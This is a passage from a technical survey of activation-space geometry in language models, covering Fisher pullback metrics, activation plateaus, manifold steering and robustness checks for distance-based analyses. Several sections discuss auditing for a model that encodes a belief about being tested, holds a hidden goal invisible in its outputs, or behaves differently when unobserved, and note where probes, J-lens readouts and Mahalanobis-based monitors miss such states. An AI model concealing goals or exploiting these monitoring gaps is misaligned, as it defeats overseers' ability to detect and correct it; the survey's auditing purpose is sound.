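In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) compared the metric with Euclidean and cosine distance. They wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, chose 200, and made 50 variants of each by replacing a single token with one of its near neighbours. Including the originals, this gave 10,200 prompts for each of two small models. For each message, they ranked all 1,275 pairs of prompts by distance under each metric and by the actual KL divergence between the model's predictions, averaged over both directions. The table shows the average rank correlation.

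| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, along the path between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The distance in the last row is the sum of short steps along the straight line from one prompt to the other, with the metric recomputed at six points. Most of the gain comes from the Jacobian and the path, and little comes from the Fisher matrix. When Cavanagh and colleagues kept the Jacobian and the path but measured ordinary Euclidean distance between the output probabilities, the correlations were still 0.81 and 0.86.

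Euclidean distance can underrate edits that change the model's output a lot. In one family of prompts, the original message was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Changing "you" to "Vous" or "vous" made Qwen reply in French, and these two edits changed its predictions more than any of the other 48. The path version of the Fisher distance ranked them second and first, while Euclidean distance ranked them 32nd and 44th. Euclidean distance also did poorly on adversarial messages, such as attempts to get into someone else's account. On these messages, its average correlation with how much each edit changed the reply to the original message was 0.12 in Qwen and −0.07 in GPT-2, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 for the path version.

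The study measured distances between input embeddings, so these numbers are only indirect evidence of how well the metric works on activations in the middle of a model. The study's design also put Euclidean distance at a disadvantage, because replacing one token with a near neighbour leaves almost every pair about equally far apart.

The study's ground truth is the quantity that the Fisher metric approximates. The high correlations therefore show that the approximation, recomputed along a path, can work for single-token edits, but not that prompts with a small Fisher distance mean similar things. When Cavanagh and colleagues used the change in the final hidden state as the ground truth, the Fisher metric no longer applied, because a hidden state isn't a probability distribution. The best predictor was then usually a pullback of Euclidean distance between hidden states, although a pullback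 of the angle did slightly better in GPT-2 for the two versions that don't follow a path. The best pullback is generally the one built from the same measure as the ground truth.

### How uneven the metric is inside a model

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G for hidden layers. They found that in GPT-2 small, even the best-fitting multiple of the Euclidean metric differed from G by more than 97% at every layer tested. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a metric that weighted a tenth of the directions equally and ignored the rest would already differ from its best-fitting Euclidean multiple by 95%.

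The number of directions that matter is easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured it with an effective rank, which would be 768 in GPT-2 small if every direction had equal weight. Its median in that model was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was 3 to 6 out of 4,096, though the calculation for these models kept only the 50 leading directions. Two activations can therefore differ greatly in nearly every direction and still lead to almost the same next-token prediction.

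This unevenness also matters for steering. Suppose a researcher wants to raise some score by ρ, such as a probe's output, while disturbing the model's predictions as little as possible. If q is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, the researcher has to minimise ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ. The solution is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

For example, let q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, and let G have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Euclidean solution is (0.5, 0.5), which lies along q and has an estimated KL of 1.25. The Fisher solution is (0.1, 0.9), which raises the score by the same amount but has an estimated KL of 0.45, because it makes most of the change in the coordinate to which the output is less sensitive. Multiplying by G⁻¹ turns a reading direction into a steering direction, much as the causal inner product does with an inverse covariance.

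Wang and colleagues tested this on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered until the new form had a set share of the probability, then measured the KL divergence over all unrelated tokens. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the identity matrix in place of G, which makes the distance Euclidean. In the median case, the Euclidean version disturbed unrelated tokens 1.30 times as much in GPT-2, 1.79 times as much in Llama and 2.45 times as much in Qwen.

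The figures for Llama and Qwen come from early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The comparison also includes only cases where both versions reached the target. In Qwen, the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of its targets, compared with 68% to 75% for the Fisher version, so the 2.45 comes from a fairly small and unusual set of cases.

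Picozzi found a much larger advantage, averaging a factor of about 12 at a quarter of the model's depth and 7 at three quarters. Smaller steps probably explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues also kept a fixed share of every step along q to make sure they reached the target, which limits how far each step can turn towards directions that affect the output less.

### Computing cost

For a single pair of activations, the metric saves no computation over the exact KL, which takes one ordinary run for each activation. The path version in *Prompt Geometry* needs six passes that also compute derivatives, and it still has to run the edited prompt. Only the version that uses G at the original prompt can predict the effect of an edit without running the edited prompt. Its results were mixed. For ranking the 50 edits of each message, it had a correlation of 0.35 in GPT-2, compared with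 0.06 for Euclidean distance, but in Qwen the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.21.

The metric starts to pay when a researcher has many candidate changes to the same activation, or wants to find the sensitive directions themselves. Computing the full Jacobian for an activation with 4,096 coordinates would take thousands of passes. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating only the product of G with a chosen vector v:

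1. Run the remaining layers twice, with the activation moved slightly forwards and backwards along v. The difference between the results gives Jv.
2. Multiply by the Fisher matrix, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ with one backward pass.

They repeat this for 140 vectors to recover the 50 leading directions of G, which takes 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward passes. After that, estimating the effect of another change takes only 50 dot products. A researcher would therefore need several hundred candidate changes at one activation before the approximation took less compute than measuring each KL directly. When steering in many small steps, Wang and colleagues also keep the Jacobian from the starting point, which they found more accurate than estimating it again at every step, with less compute.

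If the distance is computed from only the most likely tokens, a change that affects only the omitted tokens has zero distance. The approximation could therefore miss an early sign of unsafe behaviour if that sign is a rise in the probability of an unlikely word. *FishBack* got good results with 1,000 tokens, but it used only contexts where the three most likely tokens together had at least 70% of the probability. In Picozzi's more varied contexts, the top 512 tokens held 90% of the probability on average, and 94% of contexts needed more than 1,024 tokens to reach 99%.

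Steering requires inverting G, which raises two further problems. Many of G's eigenvalues are close to zero, so researchers add a multiple of the identity matrix, as in covariance shrinkage. But this makes the steering direction depend on the choice of coordinates again, unless the added matrix changes along with them. Low numerical precision can also ruin the result. In two Pythia models, the directions that Picozzi computed with 16-bit numbers had cosines of only 0.06 to 0.54 with those computed with 32-bit numbers.

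### Next token, full answer or task score

All the distances so far depend on a choice of output, usually the next token. This choice is convenient, but it can make the distance too large or too small. Suppose a model gives "Sure" and "Certainly" probabilities of 0.45 each and "Sorry" a probability of 0.1. If a change to an activation moves these to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.42, although the model is exactly as likely to agree to the request as before. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" both begin with "I", so an activation that leads to compliance and one that leads to refusal could have a distance of zero at the first token.

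Hidden states contain information about tokens after the next one. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, calls this an information surplus and uses it to explain why speculative decoding can work when a system drafts several tokens ahead from one hidden state. A metric based on the next-token prediction ignores any of the surplus that doesn't affect that prediction.

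To cover a full answer, one can feed the model a fixed continuation and add up the KL divergences at each position. The corresponding metric is the sum of the separate ones:

G_answer = J₁ᵀF₁J₁ + J₂ᵀF₂J₂ + …

Here Jₜ is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits at position t of the answer, and Fₜ is the Fisher matrix at that position. For a fixed continuation, the sum reflects the model's predictions along only that text. To estimate the divergence between the distributions over whole answers, the researcher has to sample many continuations from the original model and average their sums.

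Another option is to use a task score, such as the log-probability of an honest answer minus that of a dishonest one. If q is the gradient of this score, a small change δ has the distance |qᵀδ|. This distance ignores harmless differences in wording, but it also ignores any other change that leaves the score the same, because a δ at right angles to q has a distance of zero. A compromise is to group tokens by outcome. If "Sure" and "Certainly" count as one outcome and "Sorry" as another, the distance in the earlier example falls from 0.42 to zero. Grouping never increases the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality.

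The choice of output can decide whether one method seems better than another. Picozzi steered two small chat models away from sycophancy. For the same average effect, the Fisher method changed unrelated predictions 8 to 74 times less in KL divergence than plain gradient steering did, but the methods showed no difference on a 20-question multiple-choice test. The test was probably too small to detect modest damage, but the result is still a reason to check whether a large improvement in KL matters for the tasks people care about.

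### Information the model holds but does not use

A distance based on the output barely reflects information that doesn't affect that output. Suppose a model's activation encodes that the model is in a safety test, and the current question is "What is 7 × 8?" Replacing the activation with one that lacks this information would hardly change the prediction of 56, so the downstream-effect distance between the two activations would be close to zero. The same difference might change the model's answer to a later question about whether to report a mistake.

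Picozzi describes directions to which G gives no weight as "invisible in the output by construction". Wang and colleagues give a bound for those with little weight. If a change e has no component along the k leading directions of G, the estimated KL is at most

½ λₖ₊₁ ‖e‖²

where λₖ₊₁ is the next largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 0.0001, a change of length 10 has an estimated KL of at most 0.005. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why a poorly chosen steering direction can still work well. For an auditor the same fact is bad news, because a long vector that encodes a belief about being tested could fit easily within that bound, even if a probe could detect the belief perfectly.

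Highly confident predictions make this worse. If the top token has a probability of 0.999, raising its logit by 1 gives an estimated KL of 0.0005, compared with 0.105 when its probability is 0.7. A small distance may therefore mean only that the model already gave one token nearly all the probability. This also makes distances from different prompts hard to compare.

Picozzi suggests using output sensitivity to decide which features to examine first in audits for deception or sycophancy. That makes sense for explaining what the model is doing on the prompts at hand. But a feature would rank near the bottom if it represents a hidden goal that doesn't affect the output until the model has an opportunity to act on it. A description of the model's state could also omit such a feature and still score almost perfectly on a reconstruction test based on output.

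One remedy is to measure the effect on many prompts. In his work on reusable steering, Picozzi averages G over several reference prompts. An auditor could do something similar by keeping the conversation fixed, adding a different follow-up question each time, and summing the resulting metrics for the same earlier activation. Because δᵀGδ is never negative for any question, a direction with zero distance under the sum has zero distance for every question. The questions should include some where the suspected information would matter, such as "Is this a test?" or a request that the model might handle differently if nobody were watching.

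This can still fail if the auditor doesn't think of the right question. It can also fail if the model stores the same information at several token positions, because changing one copy may have no effect if later layers can read the others. The auditor would then have to find all the copies with a probe and change them together.

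## Large changes and activations the model never produces

The pullback Fisher metric uses derivatives at one activation, so it describes the model's behaviour only close to that activation. Patching, steering and interpolation often move the activation much further, and the output can then change far more or far less than the metric predicts.

Suppose a researcher moves an activation in a straight line from A to B, where t is the fraction of the distance covered. There are two possible next tokens, and the gap between their logits is 4 tanh(10(t − 0.5)), which stays near −4 at first, rises steeply around the middle and then stays near 4. The KL divergence for the whole move, estimated from the derivatives at A, is about 0.0000005, but the true value is 3.9. At the midpoint, the estimate is too high instead. If t increases by 0.1 from there, the estimated KL is 2.0 and the true KL is 0.88.

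Recomputing the metric at short steps along the path, as Cavanagh and colleagues did for edited prompts, would detect the jump. But the result then depends on the path, and a straight line can pass through activations that no real text produces.

### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar curves in real models. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts. They then ran the first prompt repeatedly, replacing that activation with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two, and measured the Euclidean distance the final-layer state moved.

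One pair of prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the final state hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For a pair ending with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed at a steady rate, which they take as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

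They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Mixing the activations after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve, but a clear jump remained.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each extra layer between the change and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. The MLP derivatives were largest at the boundary, so derivatives taken on a plateau give little indication of it.

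The size of the change matters when researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour. Moving an activation 30% of the way towards one from a deceptive answer might leave the answer unchanged, while moving it 60% of the way changes the answer completely. A researcher who tried only the smaller change could wrongly conclude that the difference between the two activations has no effect on behaviour.

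### Plateaus that come from the output measure

KL divergence can make a plateau look flatter than it is. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a step-like KL curve even when they changed the model's final state linearly. They made this change just before the model converts that state to token scores, so no layers remained to absorb it.

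The softmax alone can produce such a curve. In this two-token example, the gap between the logits falls in equal steps from 6 to −6.

| Fraction of the way | Logit gap | First token's probability | KL(original ‖ altered) | KL(altered ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.68 | 2.31 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.047 | 3.02 | 5.53 |
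| 1 | −6 | 0.002 | 5.97 | 5.97 |

Both KL columns start out nearly flat because the first token keeps almost all the probability. The last column also levels off at the end, so its curve looks like a step, while the other keeps rising. Janiak and colleagues measured distance before the softmax, so the softmax can't have caused their plateaus. But a plateau that appears only in KL divergence is weak evidence about what the layers do.

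Giglemiani and colleagues also compared starting points in GPT-2 small, using Euclidean distance between final-layer states. Plateaus were flatter around real activations than around random ones with the same mean and covariance. They were also flatter around real activations than around ones built from SAE features, even when the features' strengths and frequencies matched those in real activations. A plausible list of features is therefore not enough to build an activation that the model processes like a real one.

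### Later replications

Janiak and colleagues noted that Gemma was an exception, but in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated activations, which keeps their length constant, instead of mixing them. This may explain the different result, or the two studies may have used different Gemma models.

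They also examined where plateaus end when a change combines two concepts, such as gender and wealth. Let a and b be the sizes of the change along the two directions, each divided by the size that ends the plateau on its own. They fitted the boundary with

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

Mahalanobis distance and the Fisher metric both have the form √(δᵀMδ) for some matrix M. If the two directions don't interact, any distance of this form gives p = 2, even if the output jumps suddenly at a certain distance. The average p was 2.42 over 318 pairs of concept directions, compared with 2.03 for random directions. Interactions could raise p for some pairs, but they would lower it for others unless most had the same sign.

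The difference between p and 2 is statistically clear but has little practical effect. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two concepts has to be about 6% larger to end the plateau than at p = 2. For someone choosing a distance, the sudden jump is a much bigger problem than the shape of the boundary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret their result as evidence that models correct small errors in their activations, but acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes.

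In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They typically found a barrier, a zone where the output changed quickly, between two real activations. They found none between two fake activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from fake pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher in every model. These fakes have ordinary Mahalanobis distances, so a monitor based on that distance can miss an activation the model would never produce.

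They then used the barriers to decide how strongly to steer English text towards Chinese. The steering direction was the difference between the average activations for the two languages. For each activation, they chose the strength that put it in the middle of the next stable region. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
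|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Set separately for each activation | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible strength for each activation | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength. Adjusting the strength for each case added 1 point on Wikipedia and 3 points on other text, which suggests that the regions exist but knowing where they are helps only a little in this task.

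### The shape of the set of real activations

Researchers call the set of activations that real inputs produce the activation manifold. It fills only a small part of the space and is often curved. For example, models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the straight-line distance from Monday is 0.87 to Tuesday and 1.95 to Thursday. Along the circle, the distances are 0.90 and 2.69, so Thursday is three times as far away as Tuesday, just as in the calendar. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where there are no days.

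To estimate the local shape of the set, a researcher can take the stored activations nearest to the one in question, subtract their mean and find the few directions in which they vary most. Near Monday, these directions would run along the circle. The estimate depends on the distance used to find the nearest activations, so a rogue dimension can spoil it. It also requires densely sampled activations, because otherwise the nearest ones may come from a different part of the curve.

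Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid a separate search for each activation by dividing the space into regions in advance. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. Each region has its own covariance matrix, and the method assigns activations to regions largely by Mahalanobis distance from each centre. Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000 to 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to 100 million activations. One region in Llama-3.1-8B contained uses of the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees and historic registers.

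The experiments tested whether the method could locate specific information, such as which continent a place is in. The method passed if intervening on the selected parts of the activation changed the model's answer in the intended way. In the multiple-choice task, the information was the position of the correct option. The table gives accuracy in percent. DAS is a method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

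| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Factor analysers | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
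| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The factor analysers beat SAEs on all eight tasks, but DAS was best on six. The factor analysers learned their regions without labels but needed labelled examples to select the relevant parts. In Gemma, using only the region centres hardly changed accuracy on the three geography tasks but lowered it from 80% to 39% on multiple choice. Two activations can therefore share a region and still differ in information that determines the model's answer.

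To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre, then scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. The median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Prompting the model worked better than either method. Each score comes from the best of 15 steering strengths, so an untuned intervention would probably do worse.

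### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's average output distributions.

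The table shows how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve, and how far in total the outputs strayed from that curve as the researchers steered from one answer to another.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
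| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because letters and ages each lie in order along an open curve. Distance along either curve therefore grows with every letter or year passed, and two distances that both grow this way will correlate strongly unless the spacing is very uneven.

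The steering results are better evidence. On the curved path, probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words had more probability than any single answer. But both paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve offers no advantage for only replacing one answer with another. It helps when the intermediate states matter or when the steering stops partway.

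Wurgaft and colleagues describe the choice of path as a choice of metric. Euclidean distance makes the straight line shortest. A density metric instead gives a small step δ from activation h the length

‖δ‖ / √(αρ(h) + β)

where ρ(h) measures how common activations like h are, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through empty regions are then long, so the shortest path tends to follow the data. A pullback metric measures the change in output instead. When the researchers searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, the resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. The agreement was good for weekdays, with an R² of 0.77, but weaker for ages, at 0.47.

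A straight path can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B was given numbers drawn from a normal distribution and learned to predict more like them. The researchers then steered the mean of its predictions from 300 towards 700. With straight-line steering, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. If researchers steered a model's belief about being tested along a straight line, a change in its behaviour might come from added uncertainty instead of the intended change in belief.

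Constructing any of these curves requires knowing which quantity to vary, and numbers and weekdays have an obvious order that honesty may lack. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved set from activations without labels, though it still evaluates the results against a curve through average outputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) studied corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), a behaviour with a less obvious order, and found that the best steering direction differed considerably between clusters of activations, so no single direction is best for the whole space.

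### Local directions and the J-lens

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to estimate the local directions of the activation manifold at a given layer. One finds neighbours among stored activations at that layer. The other finds the local directions among the model's input vectors and uses the Jacobian of the earlier layers to map them to that layer.

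They tested both on a small network with 16 coordinates that added numbers modulo 53 and copied a list of numbers. The addition used circles and the copying used straight directions, so the correct answer was known. The directions carried forward from the input separated the two tasks almost perfectly. Keeping only the part of each activation along these directions preserved copying and reduced addition to chance accuracy. The neighbour estimates were noisier because some neighbours came from other branches of the set.

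That favours carrying directions forward, but the network was tiny and had enough coordinates to keep the two jobs separate. In a large language model, some structures, such as the circle of weekdays, form only in the middle layers. Mackey and colleagues note that neighbours at those layers may capture such structures better if the store is large enough.

They also examined the J-lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to read words from a middle-layer activation. The J-lens averages the Jacobian from that layer to the last layer over many texts, multiplies the activation by this average, and converts the result to token scores. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, so multiplying the whole activation by it treats a very large change as if it were small.

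A Jacobian also covers directions in which real activations never vary. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the model's behaviour on real inputs does not determine what these directions contribute to the J-lens. Leaving them out made the readout substantially worse in the three language models tested, so it is not a simple fix. A reassuring J-lens readout is therefore not enough evidence that a model is safe, even if its outputs look normal.

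### Checking a large change

Anyone who patches or steers an activation should also run the model at ten or more points between the original and the altered activation. If the output jumps, the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. If the output in the middle resembles neither end, the path has probably left the set of activations the model produces. Repeating the test with rotation helps because linear interpolation shortens vectors, so the midpoint of two equally long activations at right angles has only 71% of their length. Measuring the distance between final states as well as the KL divergence shows whether a plateau comes from the softmax.

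Next, a researcher can check how far the altered activation is from real ones by comparing its distance to its nearest stored neighbours with the same distance for real activations left out of the store. Mahalanobis distance from the mean can mislead here, because values that are too low are also a warning sign. With 100 coordinates and normally distributed data, real activations are about 10 from the mean, give or take 0.7. The midpoint of two unrelated activations is at about 7. Hardly any real activation is that close to the mean, but a check that flags only large distances would miss it.

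The last check is to compare the change with a control of equal size, which shows whether the effect comes from the content of the change or just from the disruption. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how models learn to handle repeated names, replaced an activation with either one from a prompt containing a different name or a random vector of the same length. The random vector contains no information about a name, so any effect it has must come from disruption.

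A fair control has to match the distance the activation moves, because replacement vectors of equal length can move it by different amounts. Suppose an activation from another prompt has the same length as the original and a cosine of 0.9 with it. Substituting it for the original moves the activation by 0.45 times that length. A random vector of the same length is nearly at right angles to the original, so it moves the activation by 1.41 times that length, about three times as far.

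The direction of the control matters too. *Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that GPT-2 responded more to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because a better baseline might explain much of the difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter control, averaging the differences between randomly paired real activations. These differences follow the natural variation of the data but represent no particular concept. If a "deception" direction changes the model's answers no more than such a control does at the same distance, the experiment gives no evidence that deception caused the change.

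## Testing whether a conclusion depends on the distance

An analysis of activations involves many choices, such as the layer, the tokens to leave out, the centring and the distance. Any of them could have produced the conclusion. To check, an audit repeats the analysis with some of these choices changed. Most of this takes little computing because the audit can reuse the stored activations.

### The procedure

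1. State the claim in one sentence. Name the objects it compares (activations, probes or difference vectors), the layer, the token positions and the data.
2. List the changes of coordinates that should make no difference, such as rotating every activation or doubling all of them. Check that the result survives each one.
3. Recompute the result under at least two other distances.
4. If the claim concerns neighbours, measure how many neighbours the distances have in common.
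5. Repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels and with unrelated concepts.
6. If the claim is causal, change the activation and observe what the model does.

The distances in step 3 should differ from the original in how they treat length, variance or the model's output. If all the activations have similar lengths, cosine and Euclidean distance will agree almost automatically, so their agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the distance. Athreya and Rosen's visualisation tool can show the same activations under several distances, including geodesic distance, which adds up short steps between neighbouring activations and so follows a curved set.

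### Changes of coordinates that should not matter

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu argue that a claim about activations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as only redescribing the same activations. They call such a set of changes an equivalence group and compare three. The smallest contains rotations (including reflections) and shifts. The next adds uniform rescaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number. The largest allows any invertible linear map, including ones that stretch some directions more than others.

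| Changes allowed | What survives them |
|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | Euclidean distances, lengths of difference vectors, reconstruction error |
| Also uniform rescaling | Angles between difference vectors, the order of Euclidean neighbours, PC1's share of the variance |
| Also any invertible linear map | Whether points lie on one line, the dimension of a subspace, a probe's scores if its weights change to match |

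Suppose an activation is at (0, 0) and has two candidate neighbours at (2, 0) and (0, 3). Rotating all three points leaves the distances at 2 and 3. Tripling both coordinates makes the distances 6 and 9, so the first candidate is still nearer. Tripling only the first coordinate makes them 6 and 3, so the second candidate is nearer.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear map if the researcher re-estimates the covariance afterwards. Shrinking the covariance or keeping only the leading components removes this advantage, because both depend on which directions have the most variance, and an invertible map can change those directions. Yao and colleagues find the same problem in SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks. Its second step alone would be unaffected by any invertible linear map, but its first step discards the low-variance directions.

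Some changes belong on the list for every claim because they leave the model's outputs unchanged. If a quantity differs between two copies of a model that behave identically on every input, it is a property of the coordinates in which a copy stores its information, not of what the model computes.

Cosines between attention keys fail this test, since one can stretch the keys and shrink the queries to match. This can have practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so two copies of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose a distance without this problem:

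d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries q of (q · (k₁ − k₂))²

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Rotary position encoding, which many models use to mark word order, allows fewer changes of coordinates, but those it allows can still alter the cosines.

Angles and Euclidean distances in the residual stream do better on this test, because rotation preserves both. A quantity that fails the test can still be useful. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the training objective doesn't determine the ordinary dot product between LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors, yet this dot product partly reflects meaning.

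Yao and colleagues accept the objection that an auditor has one particular model, whose geometry is a fact regardless of what other versions are possible. But they argue that this fact concerns one set of parameters and the training that produced it. A researcher has to show that it holds across training runs before generalising. This requirement matters less for a monitor that only has to work on one deployed model, but it is still a good reason to check the monitor's threshold before reusing it on the next version.

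### One refusal vector, used in two ways

The same list of numbers can represent different objects at different stages of an analysis. Yao and colleagues give the example of a refusal study in which Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They added the resulting vector to activations to cause refusal and removed its direction to prevent refusal.

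Suppose the vector is r = (3, 4) and the activation is (10, 5). Adding r gives (13, 9) and adding 2r gives (16, 13), so addition treats r as a displacement whose length matters. To remove the direction of r, we first scale r to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along it is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, and subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (4, −3). Starting from 2r gives the same result, because removal uses only the direction of r.

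Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues don't call either invalid. They argue that neither experiment supports a conclusion as strong as "refusal is a single direction". That objection seems right but fairly mild here, since both uses come from the same model and layer. Confusing the two objects does more harm when people compare steering strengths. One popular method equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, and another leaves them as they are, so a strength of 2 means different things in each. A third method scales a unit vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so a given strength still produces a change of the same relative size if all the activations double.

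The same caution applies to comparing Euclidean distances across layers. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) notes that a network's weights can expand or contract a whole layer, and divides each layer's distances by the largest distance in that layer. In a language model, a single massive activation could set that maximum, so the median distance would be a safer divisor.

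### Measuring the overlap of neighbour sets

To compare two distances, find the k nearest neighbours of each activation under both and compute

overlap = number of neighbours in common / k

then average over the activations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses this formula to compare neighbours in language models' hidden states with neighbours in the models' own word associations, and repeats it for six values of k from 5 to 200. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses 30 neighbours to compare layers of an image classifier and also checks other values. An overlap that is high at 200 neighbours but low at 5 means that the distances agree about the general area but not about the best examples.

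If two lists of k neighbours are unrelated, their expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of activations. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 activations, that is 1%. Lists from two distances computed on the same activations will nearly always overlap more than this, so exceeding 1% is weak evidence that a conclusion doesn't depend on the distance. Checking whether both lists support the claim is more informative. Suppose 8 of the 10 nearest examples are deceptive under cosine distance, and 8 of a completely different 10 are deceptive under Mahalanobis distance. The overlap is zero, but both lists are evidence that the activation resembles those of deceptive answers, though not for a claim about any particular training example.

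### Random and shuffled controls

Many similarity scores are well above zero even when there is nothing to find. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied this for scores that compare two networks on the same inputs. For several common scores, the value expected by chance grows with the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. To correct for this, they shuffle which input in one network goes with which input in the other, and recompute the score many times. The p-value is

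p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

Researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the score further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and about 10 of these pairs will pass a 1% threshold by chance. The shuffled analysis must therefore also search all the pairs and keep the best one.

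After these corrections, much of the reported evidence that larger models converge on the same representation disappeared. Different models still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those items no longer matched. This is a reason to prefer claims about which items are neighbours over claims about how close they are, at least when comparing models.

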